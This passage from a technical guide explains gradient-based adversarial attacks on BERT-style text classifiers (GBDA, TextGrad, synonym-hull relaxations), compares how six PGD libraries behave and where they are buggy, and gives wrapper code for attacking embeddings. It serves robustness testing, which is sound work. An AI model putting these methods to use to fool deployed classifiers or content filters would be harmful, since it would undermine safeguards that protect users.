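The mixture (0.7, 0.3, 0) has a Gini index of 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42. For a target of 0.30, $c$ is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the current distance is 0.283 and $R$ is 0.447. Multiplying the distance by 1.58 moves the mixture to about (0.816, 0.184, 0). The classifier gives this new mixture a score of 0.05 and correctly labels it positive, so the false success is gone and the search has to continue.

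Anyone implementing this from a printed algorithm should check the direction of the comparison. If the code reverses it, the attack leaves evenly mixed weights unchanged and spreads out weights that already meet the limit. For example, (0.95, 0.05) becomes (0.816, 0.184).

Three other cases need care:

- **A single token.** The number under the square root is negative. The token already meets the limit, so the code should skip the projection.
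- **Equal weights.** The mixture is at $c$ itself, so there is no direction in which to move it. A small random change breaks the tie.
- **Three or more tokens.** The outward move can make a weight negative, and projecting back onto the simplex can then break the limit again. From (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), one round gives (0.543, 0.457, 0), whose index is still 0.50. A second round gives (0.816, 0.184, 0).

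A strict limit can also leave the search stuck, as nearest-token projection can. With two tokens and a target of 0.30, no weight may lie between 0.184 and 0.816. A small step from (0.816, 0.184) towards the second token ends inside this gap, and the projection moves it back. The search can cross the gap only if a single step moves more than 0.316 of the weight, so it is better to start with a loose limit and tighten it gradually.

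### Sampling from a distribution of texts

In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) treat the weights as probabilities and search for a distribution of adversarial texts. Their gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) stores an unrestricted number $\Theta_{ij}$ for each token at each position. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, so the attack needs no projection and is not strictly PGD.

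Drawing one token at random has no useful derivative, so GBDA uses an approximation called the Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise $\gamma_{ij}$ from a Gumbel distribution to every number, then applies a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + \gamma_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + \gamma_{iv})/T\big)}.$$

For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 have log probabilities of −0.36 and −1.20. If the noise is −0.5 for the first and 1.0 for the second, the sums are −0.86 and −0.20. At $T = 1$ the sample is (0.34, 0.66), a mixture of the two tokens. At $T = 0.1$ it is (0.001, 0.999), almost entirely the second token. Over many draws, the first token gets the larger share 70% of the time. The noise doesn't depend on Θ, so backpropagation can pass through the sample to Θ.

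The model therefore receives nearly real tokens at a low temperature, even when the underlying probabilities are spread over several candidates. This reduces the gap without restricting the search to one text.

GBDA minimises the sum of three terms:

- A margin loss, which falls as the classifier approaches an error.
- A fluency term, which is lower when a language model finds the text more probable.
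- A similarity term based on BERTScore, which matches each original token to the most similar token in the changed text. It compares vectors that depend on context and gives rare words more weight.

The language model must share the classifier's tokenizer, because both receive weights over the same vocabulary. Guo and colleagues had to train their own language model for BERT.

The attack runs the Adam optimiser for 100 iterations with ten samples in each. At the start, the original token has $\Theta_{ij}$ = 12 or 15 and every other token has zero. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the original token has a probability of 84% at 12 and 99% at 15, so a draw of 128 tokens would change about 20 of them at the lower value and about one at the higher.

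After the search, the attack draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first that the classifier mislabels. The results for BERT on 1,000 texts per dataset were:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 3.5% | 0.80 |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.4% | 0.94 |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 1.8% | 0.96 |
| MNLI, second sentence changed | 84.6% | 5.5% | 0.82 |
| MNLI, first sentence changed | 84.6% | 11.3% | 0.86 |

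All these accuracies are measured after the text is tokenized a second time, which changed about 2% of tokens. Repeated draws also affect the accuracies. If each draw from a distribution had a 5% chance of fooling the classifier, at least one of 100 independent draws would fool it 99.4% of the time. An attacker who can check the classifier's answer may fairly use repeated draws, but the result doesn't mean that a typical draw succeeds.

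People can often spot the changes. Annotators who had ten seconds to pick the altered text from a pair were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 78% of the time for BAE, an attack that replaces words with suggestions from a masked language model.

The experiment did not test whether the changed texts kept their labels, and some may not have, as with the block-sparse attack. According to the first sentence of one MNLI example, pesticide levels should not exceed official criteria where these exist. GBDA replaced "no assigned value" with "varying assigned value" in the second sentence, which changed the prediction from contradiction to entailment. A reader could reasonably accept entailment as the correct label.

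### Restricting the search to synonyms

The toy search ended at "dull" because the whole vocabulary was available. If only "good" and "nice" may have non-zero weights, the attack can't reverse the review's meaning. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) similarly restrict the weights for each word to a list of its synonyms. The possible weighted averages form the convex hull of the synonyms' vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

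The hull fits the permitted words more closely than a ball does. In the toy vocabulary, the hull of "good" and "nice" is the line segment between them, where the score never falls below 0.1. An $\ell_2$ ball around "good" needs a radius of 0.57 to include "nice". That ball also contains a point with a score of −0.07, so an attack searching the ball would find an error that neither word can produce.

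The weights also make a huge search manageable. The average IMDB review has $6^{108}$ combinations of permitted words. If these combinations came from six choices at each of 108 positions, the attack would need only 648 weights.

Dong and colleagues use a softmax instead of a projection. To discourage mixtures without forbidding them, they subtract a penalty on the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j w_{ij} \log w_{ij}$, from the loss that the attack maximises. They designed the method mainly for adversarial training, and their experiments show why mixtures are a problem there. They trained a convolutional network on IMDB with different penalty strengths, then tested it with two attacks that substitute real words. PWWS does this greedily, and Genetic evolves a population of candidate texts.

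| Penalty weight | Accuracy under Genetic | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.1% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 76.8% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 78.2% | 75.7% |
| 15 | 76.1% | 78.3% |

Training against unrestricted mixtures gave much less protection against PWWS than training against mixtures close to real words. At the highest penalty, accuracy under the Genetic attack fell again. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the attack used in training focusing too much on sparsity and no longer finding strong perturbations.

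A synonym list makes the threat model precise, but it leaves out many replacements an attacker might try. Training with the method raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the Genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%. The attack chose from the same kind of list as the training, so this result is little evidence of robustness to other replacements.

### Choosing positions as well as words

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses a masked language model to generate a short list of likely candidate tokens at each position. The attack searches over the candidates' weights at each position, $u_{ij}$, as before, and also over $z_i$, the probability of changing position $i$. These probabilities may sum to at most $k$, the number of tokens the attack may change.

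Each iteration has four stages:

1. Draw 20 texts, using $z$ to choose positions and $u$ to choose replacements.
2. Run the classifier on these texts and average the gradients with respect to $z$ and $u$.
3. Take a gradient step on both sets of variables.
4. Project each $u_i$ onto the simplex, and project $z$ onto the values between 0 and 1 that sum to at most $k$.

The projection of $z$ resembles the simplex projection. It first clips each value to between 0 and 1. If the total is still above $k$, it subtracts the same amount from each original value and clips again, choosing the amount that makes the total equal $k$. With $k = 1$, the values (0.9, 0.6, 0.2, −0.1) become (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0). These are probabilities, so independent draws would change both of the first two positions 23% of the time, which exceeds the limit of one change. The code must therefore check the number of changes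 in each text it draws.

A search over mixtures of tokens computes exact gradients, but at points that don't correspond to any text. TextGrad samples instead, so it runs the classifier only on real tokens, but its gradients are approximate because a discrete choice has no true derivative.

TextGrad also uses a margin loss that becomes zero once the label changes. From then on, the search optimizes only a second term, which measures fluency.

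Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad on SST-2 with several other attacks, including GBDA and three (BERT-Attack, BAE and TextFooler) that search over words using only the classifier's outputs. Every attack could change up to a quarter of the words. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the changed text, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

| Attack | Success against BERT | Perplexity | Seconds per text |
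|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 266 | 3.65 |
| BAE | 86.6% | 287 | 1.15 |
| BERT-Attack | 86.4% | 411 | 1.69 |
| GBDA | 85.7% | 314 | 11.44 |
| TextFooler | 82.8% | 431 | 1.03 |

Better candidates could explain part of TextGrad's lead, so Hou and colleagues also ran a greedy search over the same candidates. The greedy search succeeded on 87.8% of the SST-2 texts, which suggests the gradient search adds about six percentage points. The limit on how many words the attack can change has a larger effect. TextGrad's success rate was 31.6% when it could change 5% of the words and 56.8% when it could change 10%.

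The same limit may help explain why two studies of GBDA found different success rates against BERT on AG News. The rate is 96.3% when calculated from Guo and colleagues' accuracies, but Hou and colleagues measured 70.3%. The original attack has no fixed limit on the number of changes, though its similarity term discourages them.

Hou and colleagues also attacked a BERT model trained on SST-2 with the synonym method of Dong and colleagues. TextGrad succeeded on 92.0% of texts, BERT-Attack on 83.3%, and GBDA on only 27.7%, so testing with GBDA alone would make the model look robust. Under TextGrad, the model kept 7.0% accuracy, hardly more than the 6.0% of an ordinary BERT model. TextGrad's candidates need not be on the synonym list, so the training may never have covered them. GBDA can choose any token in the vocabulary, so the synonym list doesn't explain its failure. Its search probably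 failed on this model for another reason, such as misleading gradients.

### Memory and running time

Weights over a full vocabulary need far more memory than an embedding perturbation. The figures in the table are based on a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, embeddings of width 768 and four bytes per number.

| What the attack stores | Numbers per token | Text of 128 tokens | Text of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
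| Embedding perturbation | 768 | 0.4 MB | 1.6 MB |
| Weights over the full vocabulary | 30,000 | 15.4 MB | 61.4 MB |
| Weights over 50 candidates | 50 | 0.03 MB | 0.1 MB |

Adam also needs memory for the gradient and two running averages, each as large as the weights, so a 512-token text takes 246 MB in total. GBDA's ten samples take another 614 MB. This is manageable for one text, but attacking 32 at once would take about 27.5 GB, excluding the memory used by the models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that so many parameters are excessive when most adversarial examples change only a few tokens.

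A short candidate list removes nearly all of this overhead, but the attack can miss a damaging word that isn't on the list. A tester with enough memory could run the full-vocabulary attack on a sample of texts to see how much the list leaves out.

Whether gradients save time depends on the model and the texts. In the SST-2 comparison, BAE, BERT-Attack and TextFooler were two to eleven times as fast as the two gradient attacks. But BBA, another attack that uses only the classifier's outputs, took 9.41 seconds per text, slower than TextGrad. SST-2 sentences are short, and a greedy search usually needs more queries for longer texts. Guo and colleagues, who also tested on full reviews, report that GBDA takes 20 seconds per text, which they describe as similar to BERT-Attack. For generative models, Geisler and colleagues reported that relaxed PGD matched a leading discrete search in as little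 as a tenth of the time.

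## What do the standard attack libraries compute under the name PGD?

Six Python libraries implement PGD: Foolbox, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), CleverHans, torchattacks, Captum and SecML-Torch. Each takes an array of numbers, usually an image, and returns a changed array of the same shape. An embedding matrix is also an array of numbers, so a tester can use these libraries on text once the classifier accepts embeddings as input.

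Under $\ell_\infty$, all six libraries repeat the sign step and the clipping described earlier. They differ in how far the attack can move by default, which input values they allow and what they do under other norms. Two testers who both report "PGD with ε = 0.01" may therefore have run attacks of quite different strength.

| Library | Norms | Default steps | Random start | Input limits | Mask for positions | Latest release |
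|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$: 40 of ε/30; $\ell_2$: 50 of ε/40 | On | Set with the model | No | 3.3.4, March 2024 |
| ART | Any $\ell_p$ with $p \ge 1$ | 100 of 0.1, with ε = 0.3 | Off | Set with the model | Yes | 1.20.1, July 2025 |
| CleverHans | $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ | None (old TensorFlow version: 10 of 0.05, with ε = 0.3) | On | None unless set | No | 4.0.0, July 2021 |
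| torchattacks | $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$: 10 of 2/255, with ε = 8/255; $\ell_2$: 10 of 0.2, with ε = 1 | On | Always 0 to 1 | No | 3.5.1, October 2023 |
| Captum | $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ | None | Off | None unless set | Yes | 0.9.0, April 2026 |
| SecML-Torch | $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ | None | Off | 0 to 1 unless changed | No | 1.3, by February 2026 |

The settings come from the projects' documentation and source code. CleverHans has replaced its TensorFlow 1 code, and the entries for its current PyTorch version rely on a copy in IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.projected_gradient_descent*. Foolbox's documentation lists no $\ell_1$ version of PGD, but SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd* imports one from Foolbox.

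The release dates come from package indexes: PyPI's *recent updates for foolbox*, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, Snyk's *cleverhans*, and piwheels' *torchattacks* and *captum*. PyPI's *SecML-Torch Library* gives the version but no date. PGD has changed little since 2017, so an old release can still be correct, but nobody has fixed the errors users have found in it since its release.

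### How far the default attack can move

Foolbox sets its step size as a fraction of ε, so its forty $\ell_\infty$ steps cover a total distance of 1.33ε for any ε, the same ratio that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST. ART's default step is a fixed 0.1, so a tester who lowers ε from 0.3 to 0.01 must lower the step size too. Otherwise, a sign step of 0.1 followed by clipping to 0.01 sends every coordinate with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range, and the attack never tries the values in between. The old CleverHans code prevents this by stopping with an error if the step size is larger than ε.

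By default, the total distance Foolbox's steps can cover is short for an attack with a random start. On a linear model, forty steps from the original input reach the worst permitted point exactly. A random start can place a coordinate up to 2ε from where it should end, so about a third of the coordinates fall short. On average, the attack with a random start achieves 89% of the largest possible change in the score.

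The $\ell_2$ version has a similar problem. A uniformly random point in a ball with thousands of dimensions lies almost on the surface, in a direction nearly at right angles to the gradient. From there, 50 steps of ε/40 achieve about 85% of the possible change, while 100 steps achieve 99%. For $\ell_\infty$, 100 steps achieve 100%. These calculations assume a linear model, but they suggest at least doubling Foolbox's default number of steps.

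SecML-Torch can run PGD with its own code, Foolbox's, or that of a third package, Adversarial Library. By default it uses Foolbox's code, but turns off the random start and replaces Foolbox's relative step size with a fixed one. SecML-Torch's default PGD attack therefore differs from Foolbox's, even though both use the same search code.

SecML-Torch's tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* uses five steps of 0.02 with ε = 0.1, so the perturbation reaches the ε boundary only if all five steps point the same way. The tutorial recommends several implementations partly so that users can check one against another. Such a check needs the same norm, loss, step size and starting point in each run. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_pgd* shows that the Adversarial Library option supports only $\ell_\infty$ and offers three losses (cross-entropy, the difference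 of logits, and DLR, which a two-label model can't use).

Torchattacks, Captum and the old CleverHans code return the last point of the search, even if an earlier point had a higher loss. They also run only one search per call, so a tester who wants restarts has to call the attack several times. ART has a setting for the number of random starts, and SecML-Torch's Adversarial Library option has one for restarts.

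### Limits meant for pixels

Torchattacks requires inputs between 0 and 1, and its attack loop clips values to that range. This is right for pixels but not for embeddings, whose coordinates are often negative.

A typical BERT embedding has length 1.22. If its positive and negative coordinates contribute equally to that length, the clamp would move the embedding by $1.22/\sqrt{2} = 0.86$ when it sets the negative ones to zero. This is about three times the maximum of 0.277 that a budget of 0.01 per coordinate allows. Any resulting wrong label would still count as a success for PGD.

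SecML-Torch has the same limits by default, but the user can change them. Running the attack with ε = 0 reveals the fault in any library. No label should change, so any change indicates an error in the setup.

Torchattacks has a separate class for its $\ell_2$ attack, PGDL2. It reshapes the images' gradient lengths into a four-dimensional array to match a batch of images (image, colour channel, height and width). A batch of embeddings has only three dimensions (text, position and coordinate), so with the default random start the code should stop with an error. An error is less dangerous than the clamp, which produces a plausible but wrong result.

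The lack of a mask also matters more for text than for images, because without one the attack perturbs the classification and separator tokens, which no user can change. Captum and ART accept a mask of zeros and ones that keeps chosen positions fixed. ART also accepts an array in place of a single ε. Under $\ell_\infty$, a tester could use this to give each token a budget proportional to its distance from the nearest other token. Common words would then get smaller budgets than rare ones because they are closer together.

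### Captum's $\ell_2$ attack

Captum, a library mainly for interpreting models, implements PGD by calling its own FGSM code at every step. That code takes a sign step and has no setting for the norm. When a user chooses $\ell_2$, only the projection changes, so the attack still moves every coordinate by the same amount and then rescales the perturbation to length ε.

The two-input classifier from the section on steps shows how Captum's sign step can make an $\ell_2$ attack fail. The classifier's score is $2x_1 - x_2 - 0.3$, which is 0.5 at the starting point. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.23, a step along the gradient lowers the score to −0.014 and changes the label. Captum's sign step changes both inputs by the same amount. After rescaling, the perturbation is (−0.163, 0.163) and the score is 0.012, so the label doesn't change. Further steps don't help, because each one moves the point along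 the same diagonal and the projection brings it back.

The attack loses more strength when a few words carry most of the gradient. Suppose a tenth of the coordinates have equally large gradients and the rest have tiny ones. Captum spreads the budget evenly over all the coordinates, so it changes the score by only $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 32%, as much as a normalised gradient step with the same budget. A classifier could look robust under this attack only because most of the budget went to coordinates that barely affect the score.

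The $\ell_2$ random start also has a programming error. The code draws one random length per text, giving a list of $N$ numbers for a batch of $N$ texts. It should add dimensions to this list so that each number scales one whole text, but it adds none because it counts the dimensions of the list instead of those of the input. PyTorch then aligns the $N$ numbers with the last dimension of the embeddings, so the multiplication fails for a batch of 32 texts with embeddings of width 768.

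By the same logic, the code works for a batch of one. With exactly 768 texts it would run, but it would scale coordinates instead of texts. This would have little effect, because in so many dimensions nearly all the random lengths are close to ε. On a GPU even a batch of one should fail, because the code creates the lengths in CPU memory unless the user has changed PyTorch's default device.

Two other settings affect Captum's attack under both norms:

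- **The gradient threshold.** Captum treats any gradient coordinate of $10^{-6}$ or less in size as zero. If a sentiment model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9999, and a coordinate changes the score at a rate of 0.005, the cross-entropy gradient is $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and that coordinate never moves. The sign step would otherwise work at any gradient size, so the threshold can make a confident model look robust. The user can set the attribute `zero_thresh` of the attack's FGSM object to zero.
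- **The default loss.** Captum computes $-\log$ of the model's output for the correct label, which is right for probabilities. Many text classifiers return logits instead. For a logit $z$, the derivative of this loss is $-1/z$, which changes sign when $z$ becomes negative. The attack then pushes the correct label's logit down to about zero and back up again. If the other label's logit stays at −2, the prediction never changes. The user should supply a cross-entropy or margin loss that accepts logits.

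Captum is convenient for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on embeddings when used with a suitable loss and the threshold set to zero, since it has a mask and no built-in input limits. It is a poor choice for measuring robustness under $\ell_2$.

### Should the attack normalise the gradient?

Captum's $\ell_2$ attack discards the relative sizes of the gradient's coordinates. A separate dispute, in CleverHans issue 1115 on GitHub (*Bug in ProjectedGradientDescent implementation?*), concerned the gradient's overall length. A user could not find any step in CleverHans's PGD that normalised the gradient before multiplying it by the step size. The user pointed out that a library from Mądry's laboratory did normalise it, and that a later paper from the same laboratory reported doing so at every step.

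A second user defended the code as both users understood it. This user argued that the papers CleverHans cites discuss only $\ell_\infty$ and do not mention normalisation. They also argued that projected gradient descent in optimisation theory uses the true gradient, and that replacing it with a rescaled one is a heuristic that interferes with the projection. They thought the choice made little difference under $\ell_2$, since a tester can compensate by changing the step size for each example. By May 2024, no maintainer had settled the question.

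The second user is right about the textbook definition, but the projection still works because it applies to whatever point the step reaches. Normalisation affects only how far the step goes. Changing the step size for each example would give the same result, and normalisation does this. Without it, testers generally use one step size for all examples, so the attack barely moves the inputs about which the model is most confident.

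Multiplying the earlier two-input classifier's score by 40 makes the classifier very confident. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25 and a step size of 0.05, normalised steps then change the label at the fifth step. Using the raw gradient would take about 1.2 million steps, even in arithmetic precise enough to represent such a small gradient.

Normalised gradient steps can overshoot a smooth peak of the loss because they keep their length as the search approaches it, while raw gradient steps shrink. Keeping the best point found and reducing the step size during the search both limit the damage, and overshooting is a much smaller problem than an attack that hardly moves.

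The CleverHans code suggests that the normalisation step was not missing. At each iteration, PGD calls the fast gradient method with the same norm and with the PGD step size as ε. The fast gradient method is supposed to take a step of exactly length ε, so the normalisation would happen inside that call. This reading is supported by an error message in the same file, according to which the $\ell_1$ version of the fast gradient method changes only one pixel at a time. That is true of the best step of fixed $\ell_1$ length but not of a step along the raw gradient. The issue is therefore probably a misunderstanding of the code, not a bug.

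### ART's $\ell_1$ step

A second dispute did uncover an error. In GitHub's *L¹ FGM is wrong + extend to all p >= 1*, a user reported that ART's $\ell_1$ attack divided the gradient by its $\ell_1$ norm. This gives a step of the right length but spreads it over all the coordinates. If $g$ is the gradient, the expected rise in the loss per unit of step length is

$$\frac{\|g\|_2^2}{\|g\|_1} \quad \text{for ART's step, and} \quad \max_i |g_i| \quad \text{for a step in one coordinate.}$$

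To first order, moving only the coordinate with the largest gradient raises the loss at least as much as ART's step of the same L1 length, by Hölder's inequality. The difference is large for text. If the gradients of the 98,304 embedding coordinates in a 128-token text were normally distributed, moving only that coordinate would raise the loss about 3.6 times as much.

An ART maintainer first asked which version the literature used, and whether PGD had the same problem. It did, because ART's PGD takes its step from the fast gradient code. The user then wrote a fix, pull request 2382. The review took a long time, partly because the new step produced different numbers from those ART's automated tests expected, and the maintainer wanted to know why before accepting new values.

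The project merged the correction. NewReleases' *ART 1.18.0*, a copy of the release notes, lists pull request 2382 both as a new feature supporting all norms and as a fix to gradient scaling. $\ell_1$ results from versions before 1.18.0 are therefore not comparable with those from 1.18.0 onward, and anyone who reports them should name the version.

The fix left the projection unchanged, so ART's attacks still rescale an $\ell_1$ perturbation instead of finding the nearest permitted point. The new code labels this projection "suboptimal" and uses it by default. ART contains an exact $\ell_1$ projection elsewhere, but the pull request added no way to select it from the attack classes.

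For example, suppose an attack on the two-input classifier starts at δ = (−0.10, 0.10) with an $\ell_1$ budget of 0.20, and each step moves the first coordinate by −0.05. With exact projection, the second coordinate falls by 0.025 per step and reaches zero after four steps, which gives the best perturbation, (−0.20, 0). With rescaling, the second coordinate shrinks by a fifth per step, so it is still 0.041 after four steps and never reaches zero.

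Even with the corrected step, the attack progresses slowly. If it starts from the original input, ART's default of 100 iterations can change at most 100 of the 98,304 coordinates. CleverHans raises an error for $\ell_1$ PGD for this reason and directs users to a separate attack, SparseL1Descent, which controls how many coordinates move at once. Croce and Hein note that PGD has no standard version for $\ell_1$, unlike for the other two norms. Their own $\ell_1$ attack, described earlier, is a better choice than either library's PGD.

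### Which label the attack moves away from

If the user leaves out the true labels, the attacks in ART and CleverHans use the model's own predictions instead. According to ART's documentation, this avoids label leaking, in which a perturbation computed from the true label can reveal that label. A model trained on such perturbations may learn to read the label from them.

Using predicted labels instead of true labels can distort test results. Suppose a two-label classifier is right on 90% of inputs and the attack can change every prediction. With true labels, the attack makes the correct 90% wrong and leaves the other 10% wrong, so accuracy under attack is 0%. With predicted labels, the attack also flips the 10% that were already wrong, which makes them correct, so measured accuracy is 10%. A tester can avoid this by supplying the true labels or by attacking only the inputs the model originally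 classifies correctly.

### Libraries that work on text

TextAttack and OpenAttack, two libraries from around 2020, take strings as input instead of arrays. An attack in TextAttack has four parts: a transformation that proposes changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping two letters; constraints that reject changes that alter the text too much; a search method that chooses among the rest; and a goal function that checks whether the classifier has made the desired error. BERT-Attack, BAE and TextFooler, which the previous section compared with gradient searches, can all be described by these four parts, and both libraries include them.

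Neither library was first published with a PGD attack, but both included HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. HotFlip scores each possible token with the same derivative that the search over token weights uses, then swaps in a whole token at once, so it needs no step size, perturbation budget ε or projection.

The two groups of libraries therefore test different threat models. Foolbox and the other array-based libraries suit the embedding-space stress tests described earlier. TextAttack and OpenAttack always return text, and they limit the change by counting edited words or measuring similarity. They are a better starting point for a developer who wants to know what users could do by editing their messages.

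Of the six libraries, ART comes closest to supporting text classifiers. It includes a gradient attack on malware detectors that read a program's bytes as tokens, but not one for ordinary text. The malware attack needs the detector's embedding table and a version of the detector that accepts embeddings directly. Any of the six libraries would need the same two things to attack a text classifier.

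## How can an image-oriented library be connected to a text classifier?

The array-based libraries pass a model one floating-point tensor (PyTorch's name for an array) and require a row of logits for each input. A text classifier usually takes two arrays of integers, the token IDs and the attention mask. Models from Hugging Face's Transformers library also return their logits inside a larger object.

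Most of these models accept embeddings in place of token numbers through an argument called `inputs_embeds`. A short wrapper can therefore make the connection:

```python
import torch

class EmbeddingClassifier(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, model):
        super().__init__()
        self.model = model

    def forward(self, embeds, attention_mask):
        output = self.model(inputs_embeds=embeds,
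                            attention_mask=attention_mask)
        return output.logits

batch = tokenizer(texts, padding=True, truncation=True,
                  return_special_tokens_mask=True,
                  return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)
editable = 1 - batch.pop("special_tokens_mask")
mask = batch["attention_mask"]
with torch.no_grad():
    embeds = model.get_input_embeddings()(batch["input_ids"])
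wrapper = EmbeddingClassifier(model).eval()
```

The array `editable` has a one at each token that the attack may change and a zero at padding, the classification token and the separator. Calling `eval()` turns off dropout, which randomly removes parts of the computation during training and would make the gradients noisy. BERT applies layer normalisation after it receives `inputs_embeds`, so ε limits the change to the embeddings before they are normalised.

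Before running an attack, the tester should check that `wrapper(embeds, mask)` and `model(**batch).logits` agree to within rounding error. They may differ if the task compares two texts. The wrapper above doesn't pass on BERT's segment numbers, so BERT would treat both texts as the first.

### Limits on input values

Limits of 0 and 1, which are meant for pixels, would clip the negative values of an embedding. Take an embedding of four numbers, (0.04, −0.06, 0.01, −0.03), and a budget of 0.01 per coordinate:

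| Original value | Range the budget permits | Range after clipping to 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| −0.06 | −0.07 to −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 to 0.02 | 0 to 0.02 |
| −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0 |

Clipping moves the second coordinate by 0.06, six times the budget. It also holds both negative coordinates at zero, so the gradient steps can no longer change them.

The limits on input values have to match the scale of the input. Captum's image tutorial, for example, uses −1 and 1 because it normalises the pixels first. For embeddings, the tester should remove the limits or make them too wide to affect the attack. Captum sets no limits by default, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) accepts `None` in place of limits.

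Torchattacks requires input values between 0 and 1. If all embedding values lie well inside −2 to 2, the tester can supply $(x + 2)/4$ and have the wrapper convert it back to $x$. The tester must also divide the perturbation budget by 4, so 0.01 becomes 0.0025.

### Keeping the attention mask with its text

Foolbox and ART pass only one tensor to the model, so they can't pass the attention mask alongside the inputs. Storing the mask in the wrapper fails when the library divides the inputs into batches. ART's default batch size for PGD is 32, so it divides 100 texts into three batches of 32 and one of 4. A stored mask with 100 rows doesn't match any of these batches, and the model stops with an error.

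Using the first 32 rows of the mask for every full batch would remove the error but give most texts the wrong mask. Suppose text 1 has 9 tokens and text 33 has 40. Text 33 would get text 1's mask, so the model would ignore the last 31 tokens of text 33. Those tokens would have zero gradients, so the attack could never change them. Texts can also get the wrong mask when a library reorders the inputs or drops those on which the attack has already succeeded.

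Attacking one text at a time avoids padding but is slow. A faster option is to put the mask in the tensor, as one extra number at the end of each token's embedding. The number is 0 for padding, 1 for a real token that must stay fixed, and 2 for a token that the attack may change.

```python
class PackedClassifier(EmbeddingClassifier):
    def forward(self, packed):
        embeds, flag = packed[..., :-1], packed[..., -1:]
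        embeds = torch.where(flag > 1.5, embeds, embeds.detach())
        return super().forward(embeds, (flag[..., 0] > 0.5).long())

flag = (mask + editable).unsqueeze(-1).to(embeds)
packed = torch.cat([embeds, flag], dim=-1)
packed_wrapper = PackedClassifier(model).eval()
```

The mask now stays with its text however the library arranges the batches. The call to `detach()` gives fixed tokens a zero gradient, and the flags also have a zero gradient because the wrapper only compares them with a threshold. Sign steps and normalised gradient steps do not move coordinates with zero gradient, so fixed tokens stay fixed even in Foolbox, which has no mask for positions.

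This works only with the random start turned off, because a random start adds noise to every coordinate. For random starts, a tester can use the position masks in Captum or ART, which also apply to the starting noise.

### Fixed shapes and NumPy arrays

To create a classifier in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the user specifies the shape of one input. For texts padded to 128 tokens with embeddings of width 768, the packed shape is (128, 769). Texts vary in length, so the tester must either pad them all to one length or group them by length and create a classifier for each group. The classifiers can share one model, so the extra ones add little overhead.

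ART's class for Hugging Face models depends even more on the declared shape. In *Backdoor attack HuggingFace Model Automatic Speech Recognition via HuggingFaceClassifierPytorch ART*, GitHub user OrsonTyphanel93 reported errors when using the class with a speech model. The user's data had shape (124, 129, 1), while the model expected a batch of one-dimensional sequences. An ART developer explained that the class builds a dummy input from the declared shape and runs it through the model to find its layers. A wrong shape can therefore cause an error before any attack begins.

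ART's attacks also take and return NumPy arrays, according to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators* documentation. NumPy works in main memory, so the tester must first copy a GPU tensor there. The copy is disconnected from the computation that produced the embeddings, so gradients can't flow back through it to the embedding table. This doesn't affect testing, because ART copies each batch back to the GPU and computes the gradient with respect to the embeddings there. However, it rules out any method that needs to differentiate through the embedding lookup.

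Two practical problems remain:

- **Memory.** Embeddings take far more space than token numbers. In single precision, 25,000 reviews of 512 tokens need about 39 GB, so the tester should convert and attack them in parts.
- **Precision.** NumPy does not support bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in newer models. The tester should run the whole attack in single precision, because bfloat16 can also round small perturbations away. Near 0.05, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00024 apart, so a change of 0.0001 may have no effect.

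### Captum

Captum needs no packing, because its PGD attack passes extra arguments to the model unchanged:

```python
from captum.robust import PGD

attack = PGD(wrapper,
             loss_func=torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(reduction="none"))
attack.fgsm.zero_thresh = 0
adv = attack.perturb(
    embeds, radius=0.01, step_size=0.001, step_num=40,
    target=labels, additional_forward_args=mask,
    mask=editable.unsqueeze(-1).expand_as(embeds))
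```

The attention mask goes in `additional_forward_args`, not in `mask`, which selects the coordinates that the attack may change. According to Captum's documentation, `mask` must have the same shape as the embeddings, so the code repeats each token's value across all 768 coordinates.

The wrapper returns logits, but Captum's default loss expects probabilities, so the code uses cross-entropy instead. PyTorch raises no error if the default loss receives logits, even negative ones, so the mistake is easy to miss. Captum's tutorial also uses cross-entropy for its PGD example. The setting `reduction="none"` gives one loss per text, as Captum requires.

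Adding a softmax to the wrapper would also make the default loss valid, but rounding could then reduce the gradient to zero on confident predictions. Keeping the logits and changing the loss is safer.

### Foolbox and ART

Both libraries can use the packed wrapper. In Foolbox, the attack is:

```python
import foolbox as fb

limit = packed.abs().max().item() + 0.01
fmodel = fb.PyTorchModel(packed_wrapper, bounds=(-limit, limit),
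                         device=packed.device)
attack = fb.attacks.LinfPGD(abs_stepsize=0.001, steps=40,
                            random_start=False)
_, adv, wrong = attack(fmodel, packed, labels, epsilons=0.01)
```

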